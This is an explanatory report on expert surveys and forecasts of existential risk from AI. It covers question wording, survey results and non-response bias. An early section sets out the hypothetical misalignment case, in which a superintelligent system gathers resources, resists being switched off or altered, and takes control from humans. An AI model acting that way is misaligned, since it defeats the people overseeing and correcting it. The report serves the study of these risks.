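# Expert opinion on existential risk from advanced AI, and how endorsements affect its credibility

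## What are experts being asked when they are asked about existential risk from AI?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. The subject once interested mainly philosophers and a few computer scientists, but legislators and newspapers now discuss it too. People who know the technology well disagree widely about it. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, considers it far less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), a news guide to the debate. Researchers have tried to measure expert opinion with surveys and forecasting panels, and many experts have volunteered their views in open letters, posts and on book covers. These opinions are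 hard to compare because the experts were often talking about different things.

The central worry begins with several companies' aim to build AI that matches and then surpasses people at almost any mental work. AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks is usually called superintelligence. Developers train such systems instead of writing out their goals line by line, and training may produce goals the developers did not intend, a failure known as misalignment. A system with almost any open-ended goal would have reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off or altering it, since either would get in the way of the goal. If it were also more capable than the people trying to correct it, they would probably fail, and they might not get a second attempt. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) stress in *The Economics of p(doom)* that the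 machine need not be hostile or conscious, because a conflict of aims, for example over who gets the energy, is enough.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes two routes to disaster besides misalignment. One is misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do harm, for example by designing a biological weapon. The other is systemic risk, which builds up as AI spreads through the economy and politics without anyone intending the result. When experts estimate the risk "from AI", some may include all three and others only the risk of a runaway system.

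### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Extinction is the simplest outcome to define, but researchers still have to choose a threshold. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), where experts and experienced forecasters estimated and debated risks to humanity, extinction meant a world population below 5,000.

Existential risk covers more than human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), included any outcome that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life from Earth, even if that life survived. The loss must be permanent. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as a horrible but endurable risk because humanity could eventually recover. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also rejects equating existential catastrophe with extinction, in part because humanity will inevitably die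 out at some point.

After extinction, the form of existential catastrophe that matters most in the AI debate is permanent disempowerment, a lasting loss of human control over the future that people may survive. Major surveys count the two together. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), for example, asked researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". But some experts view the two outcomes quite differently. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the company's board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it" and, more tentatively, that "most people could die" (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Someone who thinks this way could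 give a high probability for disempowerment and a much lower one for extinction, but a question that combines them yields a single number from which neither can be recovered.

In forecasting studies, a catastrophe is an event that kills a set share of humanity. Ezra Karger, who helped to run the XPT, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the organisers asked separately about extinction and about the death of at least 10% of the world's population (more than 800 million people today) within five years. Possibly nothing in recorded history would meet that threshold. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the Mongol conquests and the Black Death as the nearest cases, each of which killed about 20% of humanity, but over decades. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT,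 reported that the tournament's median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, but only a 3% chance that it would cause extinction.

Other researchers use the same word for much smaller events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic" harm within five years if governments and companies carry on as usual. But "catastrophic" there could mean a million deaths, or $100 billion of financial loss with no deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows how much the threshold matters. It reports on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP),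 whose members have answered repeated rounds of questions since 2025. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. For AI killing a tenth of humanity by then, the median was 1% or 5%, depending on how fast AI progresses.

The loosest of the four is an "extremely bad" long-run effect. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of very advanced AI on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Extinction is only an example, so each respondent decides what else is bad enough to count, perhaps a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

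### What a probability means here

An estimate of existential risk from AI is a personal probability, a number that expresses how strongly someone believes the outcome will happen. Experts can't calculate it from past cases, as an insurer can with house fires, because there is no record of civilisations that built superintelligence. Someone who gives 10% thinks the outcome is about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. Two people can look at the same evidence and reach different numbers without either making an arithmetic mistake.

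P(doom) is the informal name for a person's own probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People often give it without a date or a definition. The Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts his at 10–20%, but Axios reports that he told CNN anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". That is a reason to distrust small differences, such as between 10% and 15%, but a weaker reason to ignore the difference between 0.1% and 10%, which would lead most people to act differently. Listeners may also misunderstand the number. Axios observes that inside a laboratory, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear it as they would if an aircraft maker's head of safety gave the same odds of disaster before take-off.

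An estimate needs at least an outcome, a date and a statement of its assumptions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", without defining that outcome or setting a date. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the same company, gave a more exact estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. According to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*, Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low and worries about future ones that could improve themselves. His estimate must therefore include an unstated judgement about whether such systems will arrive within the decade.

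The LEAP forecasts show how much experts' probability estimates for the same outcome can change with the date and the assumption in the question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period. It asked them to assume first that AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI a capable assistant, and then that it is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

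| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The lowest and highest figures differ more than a hundredfold, and they come from the same group of people in the same survey.

Growiec and Prettner set out the assumptions as a chain. Let *p*₁ be the probability that transformative AI, able to do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within the chosen period. Let *p*₂ be the probability that it then takes over the important decisions, *p*₃ the probability that its goals are misaligned from the start, and *p*₄ the probability that goals which began well go wrong later and nobody can correct them. Then

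p(doom) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ + *p*₁ × *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄

Someone who knows nothing and sets all four probabilities at 50% gets 12.5% from the first path and 6.25% from the second, or about 19% in total. Someone who is certain that transformative AI is coming, but puts takeover at 30%, initial misalignment at 30% and later failure at 50%, gets 9% plus 10.5%, or about 20%. Both sets of values are illustrations by Growiec and Prettner, who know of no study that has asked experts to estimate the steps separately. The two people would seem to agree, but if they were asked how likely doom is *if* transformative AI arrives, the first would say 37.5% and the second 19.5%. The chain leaves out misuse and accidents, so someone who worries about those would have to add to either total.

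### One number for many people

Researchers usually condense hundreds of answers into one figure, and the choice of figure matters a great deal when a few answers are very high. Suppose five experts answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 90%. The median, the middle answer in order of size, is 5%. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 21.2%, which is higher than four of the five answers. If the last expert had said 20% instead of 90%, the mean would fall to 7.2% and the median would still be 5%. A journalist could also correctly report that two of the five experts put the risk at 10% or higher.

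Real answers have the same lopsided shape. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) uses 1,321 of the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 as its human comparison group. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks. The mean is pulled up by a worried minority, so it partly reflects how high their estimates are, which a reader may also want to know. Neither figure shows how much the respondents disagree.

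### Who counts as an expert

Surveys most often question machine-learning researchers, who design and train AI systems. These researchers know how the technology works and how often promising methods disappoint. Grace and colleagues, who surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, caution that they are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it, and may know little about the non-technical forces that will shape what happens. Many also work on problems unrelated to superintelligence.

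AI safety researchers have spent the most time studying how advanced systems could go wrong and what might prevent it. But few people choose this career without already thinking the danger is serious, so a high average estimate of the risk among them partly reflects who enters the field.

Staff at the leading laboratories may belong to either group, and they have seen models that the public has not. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, therefore think it reckless not to take their warnings seriously, while conceding that outsiders cannot check them. Critics answer that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would favor large incumbents. But employees with shares also have a financial reason to play down a danger that might lead a government to halt the work. In an allegation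 that outsiders also cannot check, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and voice fear in private.

Superforecasters are people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate. They are practised at weighing evidence and avoiding overconfidence, and most are not AI specialists. The XPT's organisers write in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that this accuracy was "over short time horizons", and forecasts for 2100 cannot be scored yet.

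Economists, political scientists, biologists and lawyers know things that the technical groups don't, such as how governments respond to emergencies or what it takes to turn a pathogen into a weapon, but they may have only a general idea of how developers train a model. Organisers of expert panels mix these groups in different proportions. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts in the panel's second round, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks. More than half were therefore economists or think-tank staff, whereas Grace and colleagues surveyed only people who had published at leading AI venues. Because the two groups of respondents differ, their medians could differ even if no one has changed their mind.

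### How an opinion becomes public

Surveys are the most controlled way to collect expert opinion. The researcher chooses whom to ask and how to word the question, and a respondent who finds the idea silly can enter 0%. Respondents are usually anonymous, so they have no reputation to protect and no particular reason to think for long.

With a signed statement, an organiser writes the text and other people add their names. The best-known example, from the Center for AI Safety in 2023, is a single sentence, reprinted by Grey and Segerie, which states that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability or date, so a person who puts the risk at 1% can sign it as honestly as one who puts it at 90%. The list of names also doesn't show who read the sentence and declined to sign.

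People who issue a personal warning choose its wording and timing, which makes it more informative about the individual, but the public hears only from those who decide to speak. Such warnings can also contain different kinds of claim. In the posts of September 2026, Hubinger gave his own estimate, while Coxon reported what other people in the industry believe. So did Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, who wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Marks said he was posting in a personal capacity (Fortune, 2026).

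An endorsement is a named person's public support for a claim, a statement or a book. Endorsements of books are also called blurbs, and publishers collect them before publication and print the favourable ones. An advance review also comes before publication, from a trade journal or from a reader whom the author or publisher invited to look at the manuscript, but it may be critical. Both are opinions about a whole book, so they may reflect its style or purpose as well as its thesis. Someone who recommends *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, may accept its conclusion or may think only that the argument deserves a wide hearing, and readers often can't tell which from a line or two of praise.

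## What have large surveys of AI researchers found?

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a poll of experts from 2012 and 2013, years before chatbots made AI catastrophe a popular subject. The experts gave a chance of about one in three that high-level machine intelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. The number is striking for its time, but it combines very different outcomes. Lasting mass unemployment might count as bad, for example, but few people would call it an existential catastrophe.

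The best-developed series since then is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which separates "bad" outcomes from "extremely bad" ones. The research group AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost the same questions each time. The 2023 wave had the most respondents.

### Whom AI Impacts asked, and how

In the summer of 2022, Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published in the previous year at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 took part. In October 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to every author whose contact details they could find. Of the roughly 20,000 people contacted, 2,778 answered. Respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, so the larger pool did not by itself change the results much.

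A survey of this kind will overstate concern if worried researchers are more likely to respond. Katja Grace, who led all four waves, describes the precautions against this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts also paid respondents (typically $50), announced the survey in advance and sent many reminders. About 15% of those contacted took part in 2023, which Grace considers normal or high for such a large mailing to specialists. Some critics still suspect that concerned researchers were more likely to reply.

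The organisers had too many questions for a quarter-hour survey, so they showed most of them to a randomly chosen 5% to 50% of respondents. For example, only 655 people answered one of the questions about extinction, because most of the other two thousand were given a different version. Readers have often misread such low numbers as a sign that people skipped the question. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and even the most skipped question was answered by 90%. Because the questions were assigned at random, the smaller group should resemble the full set of respondents, though its average is less precise.

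Random assignment also let the organisers test the effect of their wording. Two random halves of the same group should hold much the same views, so if they answer two versions of a question differently, the wording is probably the cause.

### What researchers said about extinction

Each respondent received one of three questions about the probability of either extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. One was about "future AI advances causing" this outcome, with no time limit. Another used the same wording but added "within the next 100 years". The third also had no time limit, but it specified "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause.

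Almost all respondents also answered the question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, which Grace and colleagues define as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that it would exist at some point and divide 100% among possible effects, including an "extremely bad" one.

| Question in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
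|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment, no date | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The mean answer was 16.2% for the undated question and 14.4% for the version limited to 100 years. Grey and Segerie repeat the second figure as the researchers' estimate of "extinction risk", which is too narrow a label because the question also covered disempowerment. Grace thinks that literal extinction may account for only a small part of these estimates. Some respondents wrote comments about other disasters, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those.

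The answers are not fully consistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the loss-of-control question should have produced a lower probability than the undated one, but its median was twice as high (10% versus 5%). Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, and perhaps naming a mechanism makes a disaster easier to imagine. The medians also exaggerate the difference between the two sets of answers. Survey respondents tend to choose round numbers, and 51% answered 10% or more to the loss-of-control question, compared with 47% for the undated one. Because those shares fell on either side of 50%, a difference of four percentage points moved the median from 5% to 10%.

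The mean for an "extremely bad" effect was 9%, well below 16.2%, although the phrase covers at least as many outcomes and respondents were told to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. One possible reason is that they had to divide 100% among the possible outcomes, so giving more to disaster meant giving less to something else. No single figure should be treated as the researchers' estimate. Across the four versions of the question, the typical respondent put the chance of something comparable to extinction at about 5% or 10%, and a large minority, or in one case a slight majority, put it at 10% or more.

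These figures are still far below those from an audience that gathered to hear about the danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% among people at a Harvard University event, who answered a slightly altered version of the undated question before it began. The wording and the date may explain some of the difference, but people who choose to attend a talk on existential risk are not a representative sample. ESPAI's organisers wrote to everyone on a list of authors to avoid that kind of sample.

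### Why an optimist can still fear the worst

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 68.3% of respondents also thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The two findings are consistent because respondents divided probability among several outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

A researcher might give a 20% chance to an extremely good outcome, 40% to a good one on balance, 20% to a neutral one, 15% to a bad one on balance and 5% to an extremely bad one. Good outcomes add up to 60% and bad ones to 20%, so this researcher counts as an optimist, but also sees a 1 in 20 chance of something like human extinction. Patients make this kind of judgement when they agree to a risky operation that will probably help them.

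About a third of all respondents (48% of 68.3%) were optimists who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In the whole sample, 58% gave it at least a 5% chance. The remaining 25 percentage points must have come from the 32% who were not optimists, so about four in five of that group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

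A survey that asks only about general outlook will miss most of this, because a person can expect a good result and still consider the chance of a disaster much too high, particularly if the disaster would be permanent. Grace and colleagues mention a 2023 Generation Lab poll of 216 computer science professors, in which 20% were extremely optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end", 52% were somewhat optimistic, and 17% were pessimistic. The combined 72% who were optimistic is close to ESPAI's 68.3%, and on its own could give the impression that the profession isn't worried.

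Respondents disagreed about the risk, but their seniority had little effect on the probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes.

### What changed from one wave to the next

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for an extremely bad outcome dropped from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% dropped from 48% to 38%. On this question, researchers on average became somewhat less worried in the year after ChatGPT appeared. On the two more direct questions that AI Impacts asked in both years, the medians stayed at 5% and 10%, but only 149 and 162 people answered them in 2022, too few to detect a modest change.

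Over the same period, researchers came to expect advanced AI much sooner. The aggregate forecast in 2016 gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of being feasible by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The wider pool of venues is unlikely to explain this 13-year shift in little over a year, because opinions were similar across venues.

The dates deserve less trust than the direction in which they moved. AI Impacts asked another random group when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, which sounds almost the same as doing every task. The 2023 respondents did not give that an even chance until 2116. That was 48 years earlier than the 2022 forecast of 2164, so both measures moved the same way. Grace and colleagues do not know why the two measures are so far apart. They also found that respondents who named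 a year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

The case for extinction risk is stronger if AI quickly becomes far more capable than the people who must correct it. Respondents in 2023 read an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI vastly better than humans at all professions would arrive within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance that it would arrive within 30 years.

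Respondents were also doubtful about one of the traits that would make such AI dangerous. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance. Opinions on it varied widely, and even a lower chance can be worrying.

AI Impacts had not released the 2024 results when Grace wrote the *FAQ* in 2025, but it has since published them. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums them up as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The respondents had again published at top AI venues. Their answers are more recent than the widely quoted figures from 2023, but they also predate the advances of 2025 and 2026.

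### Extinction was not the worry most researchers put first

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The manipulation of public opinion followed at 79%. The share was 73% both for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals, the scenario closest to the classic extinction argument, ranked seventh.

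That ranking is hard to interpret because people may call a scenario concerning if it is likely, if it would be terrible, or both. Deepfakes already existed in 2023, while most respondents thought a catastrophe from a powerful AI was unlikely. Someone could rank deepfakes higher and still believe that such a catastrophe would be far worse. In late 2025 the expert panel run by Saeri and colleagues judged the severity of harm over the following five years, and false information was still among the top five risks, alongside dangerous capabilities, competitive pressure between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power.

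O'Donovan and colleagues (2025), at University College London (UCL), surveyed over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries, a larger sample than ESPAI's, and drew a more reassuring conclusion. They asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted thousands of written replies by hand. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, they answer the title question with "Our survey suggests not".

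The UCL survey is good evidence of what comes to researchers' minds first when nobody has suggested an answer, but weaker evidence of how probable they think extinction is. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance could sensibly name misinformation as their greatest worry, because it is happening now and they may be able to do something about it. That researcher would count towards both the "not concerned" result in the UCL survey and the 5% median in the AI Impacts survey. The two surveys therefore disagree less than their headlines do. They would be harder to reconcile if UCL had asked for a probability and most people had answered zero.

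The UCL respondents may also not represent the field well. AI Impacts puts their response rate at 4%, and says the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys and did not report any attempt to measure nonresponse bias. AI Impacts runs a competing survey and has an interest in the comparison, but the low response rate is a real weakness, because even a sample of four thousand can mislead if the 96% who did not answer have different views.

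For ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents in 2023 how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. A majority thought misunderstanding played a large part, with 44% answering "to a large extent" and 11% "almost entirely". Yet most of the full sample gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Perhaps many researchers think the danger is real but that most people fear the wrong things.

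Respondents agreed more about the need for work on the problem. Grace and colleagues summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. They did not generally think it more valuable to work on *today* than other problems. But 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. The organisers defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities, so respondents who favoured it could have had in mind work on misinformation or bias as well as extinction.

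### How fast do researchers want AI to advance?

In 2023, AI researchers were divided over the pace of AI progress, despite concern about extreme outcomes. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change in speed affected all projects equally. Of the respondents, 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". Slightly more respondents therefore preferred faster progress (39%) than slower progress (35%).

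The condition that all projects slow down together made slower progress easier to support, since a researcher might welcome a slowdown that applied to everyone but oppose one that left a rival company or country free to continue. Even so, only about a third of respondents supported it.

In the UCL survey, four in ten respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). But "as quickly as possible" is an extreme position that someone happy with the present speed could reject. Those who disagreed may therefore include many who share the view of the 27% of ESPAI respondents who wanted no change. Just over half of the UCL respondents also thought AI research would inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence, a system at least as good as humans at most tasks. The question set no date, so those who agreed may have been thinking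 of ten years or a hundred.

Opinion may have moved since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that in November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. This would be a large change from 35% in 2023 if the researchers and the question were comparable, but a news report is not enough to establish that they were. "Slowing or stopping" includes a more drastic option than any in ESPAI, and a person may want to restrain frontier systems while wanting the rest of AI to advance faster. Before treating the result as a trend, a reader would need to know how the organisers chose the researchers, how many declined to answer and what the exact options were.

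### The surveys side by side

Grace and colleagues summarise two smaller surveys that help put the ESPAI results in context. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences from which AI Impacts drew its 2022 respondents. In 2022, Michael and colleagues surveyed authors at computational linguistics conferences, who study how computers process language.

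| Date | Population | Respondents | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | Authors at NeurIPS or ICML | 524 | 20% | Probability of an "extremely bad" effect | Median 2% |
| 2022 (ESPAI) | Authors at NeurIPS or ICML | 738 | About 17% | Probability of an "extremely bad" effect | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| 2022 (Michael and colleagues) | Authors in computational linguistics | 327 | 5% | Could AI decisions plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century? | 36% agreed |
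| 2023 (ESPAI) | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 | 15% | Probability of an "extremely bad" effect | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| 2025 (O'Donovan and colleagues) | AI researchers in over 90 countries | Over 4,000 | 4% | Should AI be developed as quickly as possible? | 40% against, 29% for |

The 2019 and 2022 surveys are the most comparable, because they drew on the same conferences and asked about the same outcome. The median rose from 2% to 5%, but it had already been 5% in the 2016 wave of ESPAI. A gap of three percentage points between two surveys is therefore not reliable evidence of growing alarm. It may come from who happened to reply or from small differences in procedure.

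Computational linguists look more sceptical. Almost two thirds of those who responded rejected the idea that a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was even plausible, in the same year that 48% of ESPAI respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Specialists in language may have been less worried than other AI researchers, but the two surveys also asked different questions. The linguistics question covered only this century and only decisions made by AI systems, which would leave out a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus. ESPAI respondents could count any cause and any date, and they had been told to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. Because only 5% of the linguistics authors replied, it is impossible to tell how much of the contrast reflects a difference of opinion between the two fields.

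## How far can the survey numbers be trusted?

Critics of ESPAI also point to its low response rates. In 2023, AI Impacts had working email addresses for 18,459 researchers and heard back from 2,778, or 15%. Critics also doubt that respondents meant the percentages they typed, that their forecasts are consistent with one another, and that an organisation with AI Impacts' backers would ask neutral questions. AI Impacts has replied to most of these objections, though some replies are more convincing than others.

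### The 85% who did not reply

A short calculation shows how far the silent researchers' views would have to differ for non-response bias to change ESPAI's best-known result, the median of 5%. Of the respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. For the median of everyone invited to be at least 5%, half of them must share that view. The respondents contribute 0.15 × 0.58, or 8.7 percentage points, and the rest must come from the 85% who did not reply. The share needed among those people is

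(0.5 − 0.15 × 0.58) / 0.85 ≈ 0.49

The median stays at 5% or more if at least about 49% of the researchers who did not reply would have given 5% or more, which is not much lower than the 58% among those who did reply. If the share were ten percentage points lower among those who did not reply, the median would fall below 5%, perhaps to 2% or 3%. Without any assumption about the people who did not reply, the share of all invited researchers who would give at least 5% could be anywhere from 9% to 94%.

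It is easier to judge how much more likely worried researchers might have been to reply than other researchers. The table applies several ratios between the two groups' response rates to the 2023 results. In each column, "worried" researchers are those whose answers were at or above the threshold.

| Worried researchers' likelihood of replying | Share of all invited giving at least 5% | Share giving at least 10% |
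|---|---|---|
| The same as others | 58% | 38% |
| 1.5 times as high | 48% | 29% |
| Twice as high | 41% | 23% |
| Three times as high | 32% | 17% |

The median drops below 5% once the ratio reaches about 1.4. Paul Christiano, commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), called a ratio of three "implausibly large" and said even two would surprise him, because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. The largest ratio he saw between demographic groups, such as academics and industry staff, was about 1.5. He thought 1.5 was a reasonable guess for groups with different opinions too, in which case the share of researchers giving at least 10%, roughly 40% in the survey, might really be 30% or 50%.

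Christiano was answering a forum user called Lilly, who pointed out that the medical journal JAMA asks for response rates above 60%, and the BMJ for more than 65%. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. ESPAI's rate is therefore ordinary for a survey of its size, but the answers may still be unrepresentative. Lilly suggested offering $100 to a smaller random sample. Grace replied that AI Impacts had already tried $100 and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". AI Impacts still lists much larger payments to some respondents as a way to measure the remaining bias.

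Some people learned what the survey was about despite its vague invitation. Another 492 people opened it and left without answering. They could look at up to three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the questions and declined because many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If all 492 had felt as he did and would have answered below 5%, including them would have cut the share giving at least 5% from 58% to 49%. That is an extreme assumption, since many probably were busy or left before reaching the third page.

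In 2023, 95% of the people who began the survey finished it, and AI Impacts calculates that the medians would still be 5% even if those who dropped out had been the least worried of all. In 2022 only 73% finished, so dropouts could have biased that year's results more.

The best evidence against a large bias comes from respondents who had little interest in the subject. AI Impacts asked how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little", meaning that the topic had come up in conversation a few times at most, also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. They are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey to promote a cause. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%, according to Grace and colleagues. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*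 (2025) likewise reports that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned. Too many interested respondents would therefore raise the results somewhat, but removing them does not bring ESPAI's median below 5%.

(The 2024 preprint also contains a table in which 71% of those who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome over 10%. This must be a mistake, because another table in the preprint puts the same group's median at 5%.)

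AI Impacts also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry replied at 61% of the average rate, women at 66%, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations at 69%. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspected that the survey would attract junior people with less email to answer. She was right about who replied, but seniority made little difference to the answers, and academics and industry staff had the same median. Researchers in Asia were also less likely to reply. Respondents who had studied there gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, so more replies from Asia might have raised the numbers.

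Mitchell also criticized AI Impacts for not inviting authors from the main AI ethics conferences. The results therefore describe people who publish at six technical venues, not everyone who studies AI, and a higher response rate would not change that.

Non-response makes the exact median hard to trust, since a modest bias could have raised it from 3% to 5%. But it gives much less reason to dismiss the concern as a fringe view. Even if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as others, about one in six of all those invited would still give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

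### Five percent, or one in 15 million?

Respondents may also type a number that does not express what they believe. The Forecasting Research Institute found an example in a public survey it ran alongside the XPT in 2022 and reported the next year. Bridget Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, says the participants were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. When the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it first gave examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million. The first answer is about 750,000 times the second. Grace and colleagues describe the experiment as one about existential risk from AI, and concede that a similar effect might apply to their own respondents.

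The institute changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so we can't tell from the results which mattered more. A commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suggested a way to find out. One group would see rare events and answer in percentages. Another would see mostly common events, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2) or a die landing on five (1 in 6), and answer as "1 in X". If the second group gave high estimates, the rare examples would be the likely cause of the large drop in estimates. An employee of the institute liked the idea and said the size of the effect had surprised the team.

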